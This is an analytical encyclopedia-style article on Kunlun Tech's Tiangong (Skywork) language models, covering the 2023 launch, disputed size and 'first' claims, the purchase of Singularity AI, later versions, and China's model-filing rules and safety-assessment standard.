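# Kunlun Tech's Tiangong language model, from its 2023 launch to its later versions

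## What Tiangong is and how it was launched in April 2023

Tiangong (天工, "Skywork" in English) is a brand of large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text, made by the Chinese internet company Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维). The brand also covers the assistant, search and agent products that run on these models. Kunlun opened the first Tiangong chatbot to invited testers on 17 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and presented it as a Chinese match for ChatGPT. Kunlun had developed the model with a start-up, Singularity AI (奇点智源), which it agreed to buy that June. Chinese regulators cleared Tiangong for public release in November 2023.

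Kunlun was founded in 2008, has traded on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange since 2015 and built its business on mobile games, according to Li in *Yicai Global*. By 2023 it also owned the Opera web browser and the karaoke app StarMaker, as Zhao noted in *Kunlun Tech to take over AI firm Singularity*. Its 2022 revenue was 4.74 billion yuan, about $660 million. Social entertainment brought in 35 percent of that and advertising 27 percent, according to the broker's analyst 冯 (2023) in *昆仑万维(300418.SZ)：核心业务稳健，天工大模型+应用场景拥抱 AGI 时代*.

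Most of Kunlun Tech's revenue comes from outside China. Kunlun Tech (2023) put the overseas share at 78 percent. For 2025, 昆仑万维 (2026) reported 7.72 billion yuan of overseas revenue out of 8.20 billion, or 94 percent. By the figures in 昆仑万维's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), Opera alone earned $480 million in 2024, well over half of that year's total.

### Some basic terms

A base model is a general language model on which a company builds its chat, search or agent products. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further to hold a conversation. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. OpenAI's GPT-3, which several Chinese laboratories set out to equal in 2021, has 175 billion parameters.

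The parameter count can be misleading when a model uses a mixture of experts (MoE). Each piece of text passes through only some of such a model's parts, so the active parameters are far fewer than the total. Open weights are parameters that a developer has published so that anyone can download, run and test the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only if the company gives them access, which for Tiangong required an invitation.

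### Singularity AI and the March agreement

Of the two partners, only Singularity AI had already built a large language model. It began work on a Chinese version of GPT-3 in October 2020 and finished training it in March 2021, according to *Kunlun Tech's Subsidiary to Acquire the Entire Equity of Singularity AI* (Notrice, 2023). The model had 14 billion parameters, about a twelfth as many as GPT-3. Singularity AI then offered it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Notrice dates the API to June 2020, before work on the model had started. The year is almost certainly an error, and June 2021 fits the other dates.

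Kunlun says it began working on AI music in 2020 and expanded to images, code and text in 2022, when it also partnered with Singularity AI. In December 2022 it released its first set of generators under the Tiangong name. On 25 February 2023 it told investors that it would release a Chinese product similar to ChatGPT within the year, according to DoNews' *昆仑万维*, a running list of news about the company.

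Kunlun disclosed the terms of the partnership after the Shenzhen Stock Exchange asked about the plan. According to Liao (2023) in *China's Kunlun Tech Invests USD44 Million to Develop ChatGPT-Like Product*, Kunlun replied on 16 March that Singularity AI would own the intellectual property and Kunlun would receive 50 percent of the net profit from commercial use. Kunlun had also put $44 million into hardware, and there was no profit to share yet.

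### The launch

On 10 April Kunlun announced that users could register for a test of Tiangong 3.5, to begin a week later. The number matches GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. A Kunlun subsidiary also held the web domain chatgpt.cn. *Star Group Interactive Inc.股东全部权益价值评估报告* (2023), a valuation by the Beijing appraisal firm 中天华, lists the domain at an original book value of 5.68 million yuan, compared with 40,000 yuan for skywork.cn.

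The test opened on schedule on 17 April. Kunlun Tech said the system could write advertising copy, answer questions, program, reason and calculate, and could handle dialogues of more than 10,000 characters and more than 20 turns between user and model. Both figures measure length, not accuracy. Kunlun also said the output was of higher quality than that of similar products, but gave no test scores to support this.

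Kunlun described the model as 双千亿, "double hundred-billion", referring to its parameters. On its English page, Kunlun called it "the first 200-billion-level large language model in China" and, a paragraph later, "100-billion-scale". It did not explain there what each hundred billion referred to. The label most likely meant two models of about a hundred billion parameters each, perhaps a base model and a version trained further for conversation. If so, testers never talked to a 200-billion-parameter model. The launch-day headline on DoNews used only 千亿级, "hundred-billion-level", which is the safer figure to use.

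### Was it first?

Kunlun claimed that Tiangong was the first Chinese model of its size "benchmarked against ChatGPT". This could mean that Tiangong equalled ChatGPT in tests, or only that Kunlun was trying to match it. Without published scores, only the second meaning is supported.

The claim would be plainly false if it were only about size. *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (华, 2021) reported that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, in June 2021. That model used a mixture-of-experts system, so the total overstates its effective size. But the hardware maker Inspur followed in October 2021 with Source 1.0, which had 245.7 billion parameters (iNEWS, *245.7 billion parameters!The world's largest AI massive model "Source 1.0" released*, 2021). Baidu also had a 260-billion-parameter model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Tsinghua KEG, a Tsinghua University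 laboratory, had released open weights for GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model with 130 billion parameters.

None of these was a chatbot like ChatGPT, so Kunlun's claim must be about chatbots of that size, and whether it is true depends on release dates a few weeks apart in the spring of 2023. The dates for the rival models below come from *中国大模型简史03*, a history of the period by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体.

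| Date in 2023 | Model | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | ChatGLM-6B | Zhipu, with Tsinghua University | Release of weights and code |
| 16 March | Ernie Bot | Baidu | Launch event, then testing by invitation |
| 10 April | SenseNova, including the chatbot SenseChat | SenseTime | Launch event |
| 10 April | Tiangong 3.5 | Kunlun | Announcement of the test |
| 11 April | Tongyi Qianwen | Alibaba | Launch, with testing for business customers |
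| 17 April | Tiangong 3.5 | Kunlun | Start of testing by invitation |

Ernie Bot is the most awkward entry for Kunlun because Baidu had invited users trying it a month before Kunlun had any trying Tiangong. Baidu's launch was shaky, though. The company showed recorded videos instead of a live demonstration, and its chief executive, Robin Li, conceded on stage that Baidu was not completely ready. ChatGLM-6B is too small to compete on size, at 6.2 billion parameters, but from the middle of March developers could run it on their own machines with about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory.

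SenseChat comes closest to Kunlun's own description. SenseTime (2023) gave its size as "hundreds of billions of parameters" and demonstrated it in long conversations at the event on 10 April, when Tiangong still had only a registration page. Kunlun's claim to a "first" holds only if a demonstration does not count as a launch and if Ernie Bot and Tongyi Qianwen were both smaller than Tiangong.

Kunlun's announcement of 10 April, as carried by DoNews, made the bolder claim that Tiangong 3.5 was the first Chinese language model to have truly achieved 智能涌现, the emergence of intelligence. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger models of the same kind have it, often rather suddenly as size increases. Arithmetic with several digits is a common example. To demonstrate emergence, a developer gives the same tasks to a series of models of increasing size and plots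 the scores, which stay near the level of guessing and then jump.

Kunlun included nothing of that sort in its account of the launch, only a list of things the model could do. If "emergence" just means broad ability in a large model, the claim was better documented for GLM-130B. Its developers, in a Chinese account by 清华大学知识工程实验室, reported interim results 4.0 percent above GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 0.9 percent above it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. They published the code and parameters so that others could repeat more than 30 such tests. Tiangong may well have had emergent abilities in April 2023, but nobody outside the two companies could establish that it had them first.

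### The share price and the stock exchange

On 11 April, the day after the announcement and before the test began, Kunlun's shares closed 9.5 percent higher at 45.76 yuan, up 218 percent since the start of the year, according to Tang (2023) in *Kunlun Tech's Stock Surges After Chinese Internet Firm Invites Users to Test*. Kunlun began 2023 with about 1.19 billion shares, according to the balance sheet in 昆仑万维's *2023 年第三季度报告* (2023). The gain since January had therefore added about 37 billion yuan to the company's market value, nearly eight times its 2022 revenue.

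Kunlun's AI products had not yet produced actual revenue. The company told the exchange this on 16 March and repeated it in a warning carried by the newspaper 中国证券报 (2023) on 6 April, which added that more spending on AI could hurt its 2023 results. The security-camera maker Dahua and the AI company CloudWalk issued similar warnings that week, as investors rushed to buy any stock on the Chinese market with a connection to ChatGPT.

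Kunlun got into trouble for telling investors in February, on the exchange's question-and-answer platform, that its AI music model had been running since mid-2022 with partners in music, education, cars and games, and had earned some income. The exchange then sent Kunlun a regulatory letter, according to a Yicai Global news report cited by Li. The exchange said Kunlun had broken the rules because its answers did not give investors an objective and complete picture of the state of its AI business, the effect on its results and the risks, at a time when ChatGPT was drawing much attention.

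Kunlun replied to the exchange on 13 April that its AI products and content-generating models had not contributed to revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the February statement. The music income may have been too small to register in the accounts, but if so, investors could have used that information in February. The shares fell 2.7 percent on the news, to 48.75 yuan, but were still up 238 percent for the year. The exchange's complaint was about disclosure, and it made no finding on the model's quality.

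### The purchase of Singularity AI

On 14 June Kunlun announced that it would buy all of its partner, Singularity AI, for $160 million. It would pay in shares of a subsidiary, Star Group, which ran the karaoke app and some games, and would then put $400 million of new capital into Star Group. The total in the headline of Tang (2023), *Kunlun Tech to Spend USD560 Million to Acquire, Increase Capital of LLM*, combines the purchase price with this investment in a company Kunlun already controlled.

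Reports of the stakes conflict. Zhao wrote that Kunlun would obtain 25 percent of Singularity AI, while Tang put the stake of Singularity AI's shareholders in Star Group at 15.4 percent. According to the announcement, as summarised in 格隆匯's *A股異動丨崑崙萬維大升超13%,擬收購SingularityAI全部股權*, those shareholders would receive 25 percent of Star Group, and Kunlun's side would get all of Singularity AI. Zhao therefore had the deal backwards, and the other two figures describe the shareholders' stake before and after cash is added. 中天华 valued Star Group at $480 million. Adding Singularity AI, at $160 million, brings the total to $640 million, of which its shareholders hold a quarter. Adding $400 million in cash brings the total to $1.04 billion and reduces their stake to 15.4 percent.

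| Holder of Star Group | Before | After the share swap | After the $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun's companies | 80% | 60% | 75.4% |
| Happy Entertainment, the other existing shareholder | 20% | 15% | 9.2% |
| Singularity AI's former shareholders | 0% | 25% | 15.4% |

The firm Kunlun agreed to buy for $160 million (roughly 1.1 billion yuan) had revenue of 4.2 million yuan in 2022 and lost 10.9 million yuan that year. It lost 23.7 million yuan in the first quarter of 2023. The stock exchange wrote to Kunlun again on 15 June, the day after the announcement. It asked Kunlun to justify the price, say whether the deal harmed small shareholders, and explain how feasible it was to build what Kunlun called a world-leading platform for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the general abilities of a person).

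格隆匯's *崑崙萬維(300418.SZ):股東借款安排讓公司資金儲備更加豐富* contains part of Kunlun's reply of 26 June. Kunlun expected about ten medium-sized and large companies to compete in language models for three to five years, and it thought a contender needed at least $1 billion in reserve. At the end of March, it held 2.56 billion yuan, or about $370 million, in cash and tradable securities. Li Qiong, a major shareholder who had been selling shares, promised to lend the company at least half of the after-tax proceeds. Kunlun told the exchange that Li had not known of the purchase in advance.

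By the end of September, Kunlun had recorded the purchase in its accounts and owned the company that held the rights to Tiangong. It gave the purchase as the main reason its goodwill rose by 1.18 billion yuan. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that accountants cannot assign to any particular asset. The rise was about equal to the whole price, so Kunlun had paid almost entirely for the company's people and prospects.

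## Kunlun's account of its models from 2023 to 2026

Kunlun, which started out with web games, could present Tiangong as its own work once it owned the rights to the model. It argues that it has a base model, keeps improving it and has applied the same skills to other media. Within a year of the launch, it had announced two more generations of the base model. By the end of November 2024 it had added a voice model and a reasoning model, and it has since released models for music, video, game worlds and agents. According to Kunlun Tech's *About Us* page, the company published more than ten models in 2025 alone.

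The same page dates the start of Kunlun's language-model research to 2022. 冯 (2024), in *天工 AI 搜索*, writes that a Kunlun team was working on a GPT-3-style model in 2020. Singularity AI, the start-up Kunlun bought, began its own model that year, so the earlier date probably comes from that company's history.

### The version numbers

Kunlun's version numbers don't reliably show the order of its models. It launched the first model as Tiangong 3.5, but later lists, such as aifun.cc's *TianGong LM* (2024), call it 1.0. With the new numbering, a "2.0" could follow in February 2024 without looking like a step backwards from 3.5.

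| Date | Name at the time | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2023 | Tiangong 3.5, later 1.0 | First base model and chatbot |
| 6 February 2024 | Tiangong 2.0 | Base model, mixture of experts |
| 17 April 2024 | Tiangong 3.0 | Base model, mixture of experts |
| 20 November 2024 | Skywork 4.0, or 4o | Voice model |
| Late November 2024 | Tiangong 4.0 "o1 edition", or Skywork o1 | Reasoning models |
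| 22 May 2025 | Skywork Super Agents | Agent product |
| 20 April 2026 | Skywork 3.0 | New version of the agent product |
| 26 May 2026 | SkyClaw-v1.0 | Language model for agents |

The two 3.0s, released almost exactly two years apart, are easy to confuse. Skywork (2026) announced the second in a single line on social media. Its follow-up post, *What changes in 3.0*, offered users "the best models in the industry" on one platform, without separate subscriptions. This 3.0 is therefore a product that gives access to several models, presumably including other companies', and its number is no guide to the version of Kunlun's own base model. The same is true of the later 3.1.

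### From the first model to Tiangong 2.0

Kunlun launched the closed "double hundred-billion" model in April 2023 without test scores. It reported the first notable score that September, when Tiangong correctly answered 80 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. 冯 wrote that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 57.1 percent and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 56.8 percent, and that Tiangong was close to GPT-4 in reasoning.

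That was a strong result for a five-month-old model, if it was accurate. *Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a Kunlun technical report from the following June, reported a score of 76.1 percent on the same test for a newer and much larger published model. Outsiders could check only this lower score. Both scores could still be right, because Kunlun published the newer model as a base model, and further training for conversation often raises scores on this kind of problem.

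Tiangong 2.0 followed on 6 February 2024. Kunlun had switched to a mixture of experts and described the model's size only as "hundred-billion-class", without saying how many parameters were active. The main new figure was for the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to 倪 (2024), in *多模态迭代催化，AI赋能内容创作*, it was up to 100,000 tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text), or more than 150,000 Chinese characters. Kunlun had advertised the first model for dialogues of just over 10,000 characters. The new version could also discuss and generate pictures.

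Kunlun called its assistant the first Chinese AI app to run on a mixture-of-experts model of that size and to be free to all consumers. This narrow claim concerned the app's design and price, and did not rank Tiangong above any named rival.

### Tiangong 3.0

Kunlun opened Tiangong 3.0 for public testing on 17 April 2024, exactly a year after the first launch. The company described it as a mixture-of-experts model in the 400-billion-parameter class. The system could run code, draw charts and search the web several times for one question. Kunlun had trained it specifically to act as an agent.

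Kunlun also said the model's technical knowledge had improved by more than 20 percent over Tiangong 2.0, and its mathematics, reasoning, coding and creative writing by more than 30 percent. These percentages mean little without the tests and starting scores, because a 30 percent gain could be a rise from 20 points to 26 or from 60 to 78.

Zhitong Finance's *Huajin Securities* (2024), a summary of a broker's note, reported that Tiangong 3.0 had beaten GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, on MMBench and other tests. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions about pictures. A lead on MMBench would be a real achievement in reading images, but it would not show that Tiangong matched GPT-4 in writing or reasoning.

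### The "largest open-source" claim

Kunlun's most widely repeated claim was that Tiangong 3.0, with 400 billion parameters, had passed Grok-1 to become the world's largest open-source mixture-of-experts model. The news service Finance Association reported this on 18 April. Elon Musk's company xAI had published the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters, in *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), dated 17 March.

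Kunlun could claim a size record for Tiangong 3.0 only among open-source models, which outsiders could download. The same day's Finance Association digest reported that another Chinese company, MiniMax, had launched abab 6.5, a larger mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters.

Even a genuine record would have said little about ability, and Kunlun's own engineers provided the best explanation of why. Wei and colleagues described Skywork-MoE, which has 146 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active ones. The model has 52 layers, each with 16 "experts". For every token, a small gate in each layer scores the experts and passes the token to the two with the highest scores. If those experts produce E₁(x) and E₂(x), and the gate gives them weights g₁ and g₂, the layer's output is

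y = (g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)) / (g₁ + g₂).

The other 14 experts in the layer are not used for that token. The gate selects experts separately for every token in every layer, and an expert need not match any subject a person would recognise. This differs from 冯's description, in which a mixture of experts divides a complex job into smaller ones and gives each to a model for that field.

Based on the dimensions in the paper, each expert accounts for about 8.8 billion parameters across the whole model. Doubling the number of experts to 32 would raise the total to about 288 billion, a little below Grok-1's, but the model would still use 22 billion for each token.

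Kunlun's engineers built the model from Skywork-13B, an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters, by copying part of each layer 16 times to make the experts, a method called upcycling. The experts were identical at first, so E₁(x) equaled E₂(x) and the formula gave the same output as the original layer. At this point the enlarged model had 146 billion parameters but the same ability as the original. Any improvement had to come from further training, as the experts became different from one another. In Kunlun's small-scale trials, the model whose experts stayed most alike performed worst.

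Kunlun's published comparison with Grok-1 also shows how loosely size and ability are connected:

| | Grok-1 | Skywork-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 314 billion | 146 billion |
| Active parameters | 86 billion | 22 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.9 | 76.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 63.2 | 43.9 |

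Kunlun's model was less than half the size of Grok-1 and used about a quarter as many parameters on each token. It scored higher on three of the four tests but much lower on the fourth, in programming. Grok-1 was older, and xAI had finished its main training in October 2023. Better data and methods may therefore explain some of Kunlun's advantage, which is a further reason not to rank models by their parameter counts.

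### Did Kunlun publish the 400-billion-parameter model?

Kunlun probably did not release the weights of its 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. 冯 wrote five days before the launch that Kunlun would release them on the day, and the news reports of 18 April treated the release as done. A year later 明敏 (2025), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, still listed the model among Kunlun's open releases of 2024. These accounts repeat the announcement, and none describes anyone downloading the model and running it.

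The strongest evidence that Tiangong 3.0 was not published comes from Kunlun itself. Less than two months after the model's launch, Wei and colleagues compared Skywork-MoE with recent open models in a table that included Grok-1 and Kunlun's older Skywork-13B but not Tiangong 3.0. Kunlun's chairman and its founder were both co-authors, and it would be odd for them to leave out the company's record-holding model if anyone could download it.

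Other companies did not treat Tiangong 3.0 as published either. In November 2024, *Hunyuan-Large*, a paper from the Chinese internet company Tencent, called a model with 389 billion parameters the largest open-source mixture of experts of its type, although Tiangong 3.0 was larger. This is weak evidence, because Tencent's claim also left out Arctic, a model with 480 billion parameters that the American company Snowflake had published in April, a week after Tiangong 3.0 came out. Even if Kunlun had published Tiangong 3.0, it would have lost the record to Arctic within about a week.

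In March 2026, Skywork's showcase on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, did not include Tiangong 3.0. This is only weak evidence that Kunlun didn't publish the model, because the showcase also left out Skywork-13B and Skywork-MoE, which Kunlun did publish.

Without the weights, nobody outside Kunlun can confirm that Tiangong 3.0 has 400 billion parameters, so its claim to a size record can't be verified. When Kunlun published Skywork-MoE on 3 June 2024, it promoted the model as having 200 billion parameters, according to Futu's *Kunlun Tech open-sourced the sparse large-scale model TianGong MoE* (2024), but it reported 146 billion in its own paper. There is no evidence that Kunlun also rounded up the figure for Tiangong 3.0, but if it had done so in the same proportion, the model would have about 292 billion parameters, fewer than Grok-1.

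Kunlun's models are now far smaller than the largest open model. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open model. Like Kunlun, Moonshot claimed the title before releasing the weights, as The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* pointed out, but Moonshot gave a release date.

### The voice and reasoning models

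Kunlun took the names of its next two models from OpenAI, as it had with the first. On 20 November 2024 it unveiled Skywork 4.0, also called Skywork 4o, and a voice assistant named Skyo. OpenAI's voice-capable model was called GPT-4o. TMTPost's *Kunlun Tech Launches Skywork 4.0 AI Model and Skyo Real-Time Voice Assistant* (2024) described Skyo as responding quickly, speaking several languages and letting the user interrupt it. Kunlun planned to launch Skyo that December and said it would use Tiangong's search to avoid "hallucinations", false statements that a language model presents as fact. Search can reduce these errors, but a model can still misread a correct page.

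Later that month, Kunlun introduced Skywork o1, named after the reasoning model OpenAI had shown in September. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, and often checks them, before answering. Kunlun offered two closed versions, Lite and Preview, to testers who applied for access, and published a small open version with 8 billion parameters.

Kunlun said it first generated worked solutions that included planning, reflection and checking, and trained the models on them. It then used reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring each step instead of only the final answer, so that the reasoning model would learn where a solution went wrong. When the model answers a question, an algorithm Kunlun calls Q* searches possible next steps for the most promising path.

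The method was serious, but Kunlun's results for it provide little evidence about the Tiangong base model. Its headline result for Q* was 55.4 percent on the MATH test, ahead of Google's Gemini Ultra, but Kunlun got that score using DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Kunlun presented its open o1 model as an improvement on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so it had evidently started from Meta's weights. These results support the claim that Kunlun's researchers can improve a model's reasoning, but not that Kunlun had a strong base model of its own.

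### SkyClaw and the agents

From 2025 Kunlun focused more on agents. It launched Skywork Super Agents on 22 May 2025, and 杰西卡 (2025) reported that the product immediately ranked first on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. An agent's score depends on its tools and instructions as well as its language model, so GAIA results do not rank base models.

Kunlun released SkyClaw-v1.0, a language model built for this kind of work, on 26 May 2026. The model's context window is a million tokens, ten times the maximum for Tiangong 2.0. An agent needs a long window because its instructions, the files it opens and the results of every earlier step pile up as it works. However, the window only limits how much text a model can accept, and models can still overlook a detail in the middle of a long text.

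### Music, video and game worlds

Kunlun's boldest claim to world leadership is in music. It opened its SkyMusic model to the public on the same day as Tiangong 3.0 and said SkyMusic had beaten V3, then the current model from the American company Suno, with an overall score of 6.65. Zhitong Finance repeated the score but did not give Suno's score or name the judges, so the size of the lead is impossible to judge. Kunlun later renumbered this model too, and Kunlun Tech (2025) called it Mureka V1 in March 2025 when introducing Mureka V6 and Mureka O1. It described O1 as "the world's first music reasoning large model" and said that it, too, was better than Suno's.

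Kunlun released models faster that year, and for a week in August 2025 it promised a new one every day. One of them was Matrix-3D, which turns a single picture into a three-dimensional scene that a user can move through. It is a world model, meaning a model that generates surroundings that respond to a user's actions. Skywork AI's *Matrix-3D Goes Open-Source* (2025) gave links to download it. In March 2026 Kunlun presented new versions of its video model (SkyReels V4), music model (Mureka V9) and game-world model (Matrix-Game 3.0) together.

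*Skywork AI Launches Three Major AIGC Models to Tackle Core Industry Challenges* describes Matrix-Game 3.0, a game-world model that looked up earlier frames so that a place would look the same when the player returned. With 5 billion parameters, it produced 40 frames a second at 720p and stayed consistent for minutes at a time.

Matrix-Game 4.0, released with its weights on 15 October 2026, uses an ordinary game engine to keep track of the world and its rules, while the AI model turns the engine's simple images into detailed ones. The model therefore no longer has to remember the world, which was the hardest part of the earlier problem. According to TechNode's *Kunlun Tech releases open-source AI game system* (2026), Kunlun claims 60 frames a second at the lower resolution of 480p on one consumer graphics card. The design is practical, and people with that card can test it at home.

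### The "4+3" plan

Kunlun now describes its work on models as part of a "4+3" strategy. In a reply to an investor on 28 July 2026, carried by the news site Sina, it listed four lines of models: video; music and audio; world models; and base models for text and multimodal work, which handle images as well as words. It called all four state of the art. They are meant to support three AI-based businesses in short dramas, music and games.

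Kunlun has an obvious use for video models in its dramas, music models in its music business and world models in its games. None of the three businesses is an obvious match for the text line, which began as Kunlun's answer to ChatGPT. Kunlun gave the plan in reply to the investor's question about whether its models and agents could build a website on their own or with human help.

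## Permission for public release, and the apps that followed

Kunlun could train Tiangong without permission, but under rules in force since 15 August 2023 it had to clear the chatbot with the authorities before opening it to the general public in China. It did so that November. By then it was testing a search engine built on the model, and it later added music apps and an agent. Kunlun now reports more than two billion yuan a year in revenue under the Tiangong name, but most of it comes from short video dramas.

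### What the rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which six other government bodies also signed, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, pictures, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies and laboratories that develop a model without offering it to the public there are exempt. Kunlun, which earns nearly all its money abroad, could therefore run a service purely for foreign users without clearance.

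Article 17 adds two duties for providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could influence what many people think or do. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms under older rules for recommendation algorithms. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), a summary of the rules, the April draft had required an assessment of every public service. The final version also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. A general chatbot like Tiangong still falls under Article 17, since people can ask it about anything, including politics.

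The article is one sentence long and leaves the procedure to the regulators. A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which is more recent than Tiangong's clearance, describes how a company files a large model:

1. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office and collects a form.
2. It prepares a safety assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
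3. It assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts, some with its extra content filter switched on and some with it off.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or the model and applies again.
5. The national office repeats the review. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to the beginning.

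The unfiltered accounts presumably let officials see what the model itself writes, and not just what the filter lets through.

### Approval or registration?

English-language reports differ on what to call this permission. TMTPost's *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) described it as "the registration system, instead of approvals", while the Reuters reporter Ye wrote in *China Approves Over 40 AI Models For Public Use in 6 Months* that regulators had granted approvals.

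TMTPost is closer to the legal wording. The Chinese term, 备案, means putting something on record, and algorithm filing works that way, since a company can submit the details up to ten working days after the service starts. But Ye better describes what happens with a large model, which officials test and can reject. "Registration" is also confusing because the regulator uses a separate word, 登记, for a lighter procedure. That procedure covers apps that call a model another company has already filed, and it requires no safety assessment report.

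On 31 July 2023, before the rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services and told the developers that they lacked a licence to operate in China. 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, described the removals in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

### Tiangong's clearance in November 2023

On 31 August 2023, regulators cleared the first eight models, including those from Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu, SenseTime and MiniMax. Yicai reported the same day that Chinese developers had launched almost 80 models with more than a billion parameters, and that only small groups of users could test a model before regulators cleared it.

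Tiangong was in the second batch of 11 models, along with models from Moonshot, Ant Group, Meituan and Zhihu. TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) dates the batch to 4 November, 65 days after the first. Ye noted in January 2024 that the government had not yet disclosed an official list, and the regulator began publishing one that April, so the 4 November date comes from TMTPost's reporting.

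The two-month gap probably had little to do with the model's quality. Alibaba was not in the August batch either, according to Yicai, which reported that its application was still pending, although Ye counts Alibaba among the first companies to receive approval. Approval is also no longer much of a distinction. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) put the capital's total at more than 200 models, or 30 percent of the country's, which implies roughly 670 nationwide. Another 48 services completed their filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

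### What clearance shows about safety

A company that passes gets a filing number without a score, so clearance shows that officials found the model's answers acceptable when they tested it, but not by how much it passed.

A later national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives some idea of what such tests involve. It lists 31 types of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard, issued by China's market regulator and its standards agency, took effect on 1 November 2025, nearly two years after Tiangong's clearance, so Tiangong may have faced different questions.

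| Group of risks | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers |

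There are also at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones on Chinese history, beliefs and ethnic groups. Without them, a developer could pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

These are mostly tests of what a chatbot writes. Accuracy counts toward the 90 percent only in services such as medical or financial information, so an ordinary assistant could pass while getting many facts wrong. None of the 31 types specifically covers helping a user build a weapon or break into a computer, or an agent acting harmfully on its own. A pass also applies to the model as it was when tested. Kunlun replaced the first Tiangong with a model of a different design three months after clearance, and under the 2025 standard the company itself repeats the safety assessment after an important update.

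Kunlun could fill some of these gaps by publishing its own safety tests. Its *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of its annual report, contains pages of rankings for video, music, reasoning and agents, but no safety evaluation. The closest thing to one is a mention that Kunlun's web-browsing agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to protect the user's security and privacy.

### Search and the assistant

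Kunlun opened Tiangong AI Search for user testing on 23 August 2023, eight days after the rules took effect and more than two months before clearance. Users ask a question in everyday language, and the model writes an answer from what it finds on the web, with links to the sources. They can then ask follow-up questions.

Kunlun billed its search engine as China's first to be supported by a large language model, TechNode reported. Microsoft's New Bing already worked similarly. The claim is Kunlun's own, and it covers only products presented as search engines, because Baidu had been testing its chatbot since March.

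The links are probably the most useful part of the design, because a reader can open the source and check the model's summary against it. This is impossible when a chatbot answers from memory.

The Tiangong assistant, available on the web and as a phone app, is the most direct descendant of the April 2023 chatbot. In January 2025 Kunlun added to it the reasoning and voice models it had announced two months earlier. The voice model takes in speech directly. Older voice assistants turn speech into text, pass the text to a language model and read out the reply, and they can lose information such as tone at each step.

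### Music and companions

In August 2024 Kunlun released two music apps, Melodio and Mureka, both based on version 2.0 of SkyMusic. Melodio plays an endless stream of generated music to suit a mood or situation the listener describes, and the listener can change the description as it plays. Mureka users make songs by supplying lyrics and a reference track and choosing a style, and they can sell the result. Kunlun said the model could handle lyrics of more than 500 words and produce six-minute songs (Zhang, 2024, *China’s Kunlun Tech Unveils Two AI-Powered Music Products*).

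Kunlun's chief executive, Fang Han, told Zhang that people who use entertainment apps are more tolerant of AI-generated content. This makes commercial sense, since a slightly odd song may still be fun, while a wrong answer can make a search engine useless. By the end of March 2025, AI music was bringing in about $1 million a month, according to Kunlun.

Linky, an app in which users chat with invented characters, is closer to Tiangong's original purpose because it depends on a language model to keep up a conversation and stay in character. The app brought in more than $1 million in its best month of 2024.

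### The agent

Skywork Super Agents, launched in May 2025, makes finished slide decks, spreadsheets, podcasts and websites from documents, pictures, recordings or web pages that a user provides. The agent plans the steps and uses different models and tools to carry them out. In February 2026, Kunlun added a Windows version that works on files stored on the user's computer.

Version 3.0 followed in April 2026 and version 3.1 in June. According to Securities Times' *昆仑万维天工3.1正式发布 两大新能力推动AI成果从Demo走向商用落地* (2026), version 3.1 added two functions. Skywork Design puts all the pages of a website or app on one large canvas, where the user can revise them and export them to the design program Figma. Dynamic Workflows splits a big job, such as rewriting all the text on a website, among dozens of agents or more than a hundred. Some agents do the work while others check it, and the system can resume where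 it stopped after an interruption.

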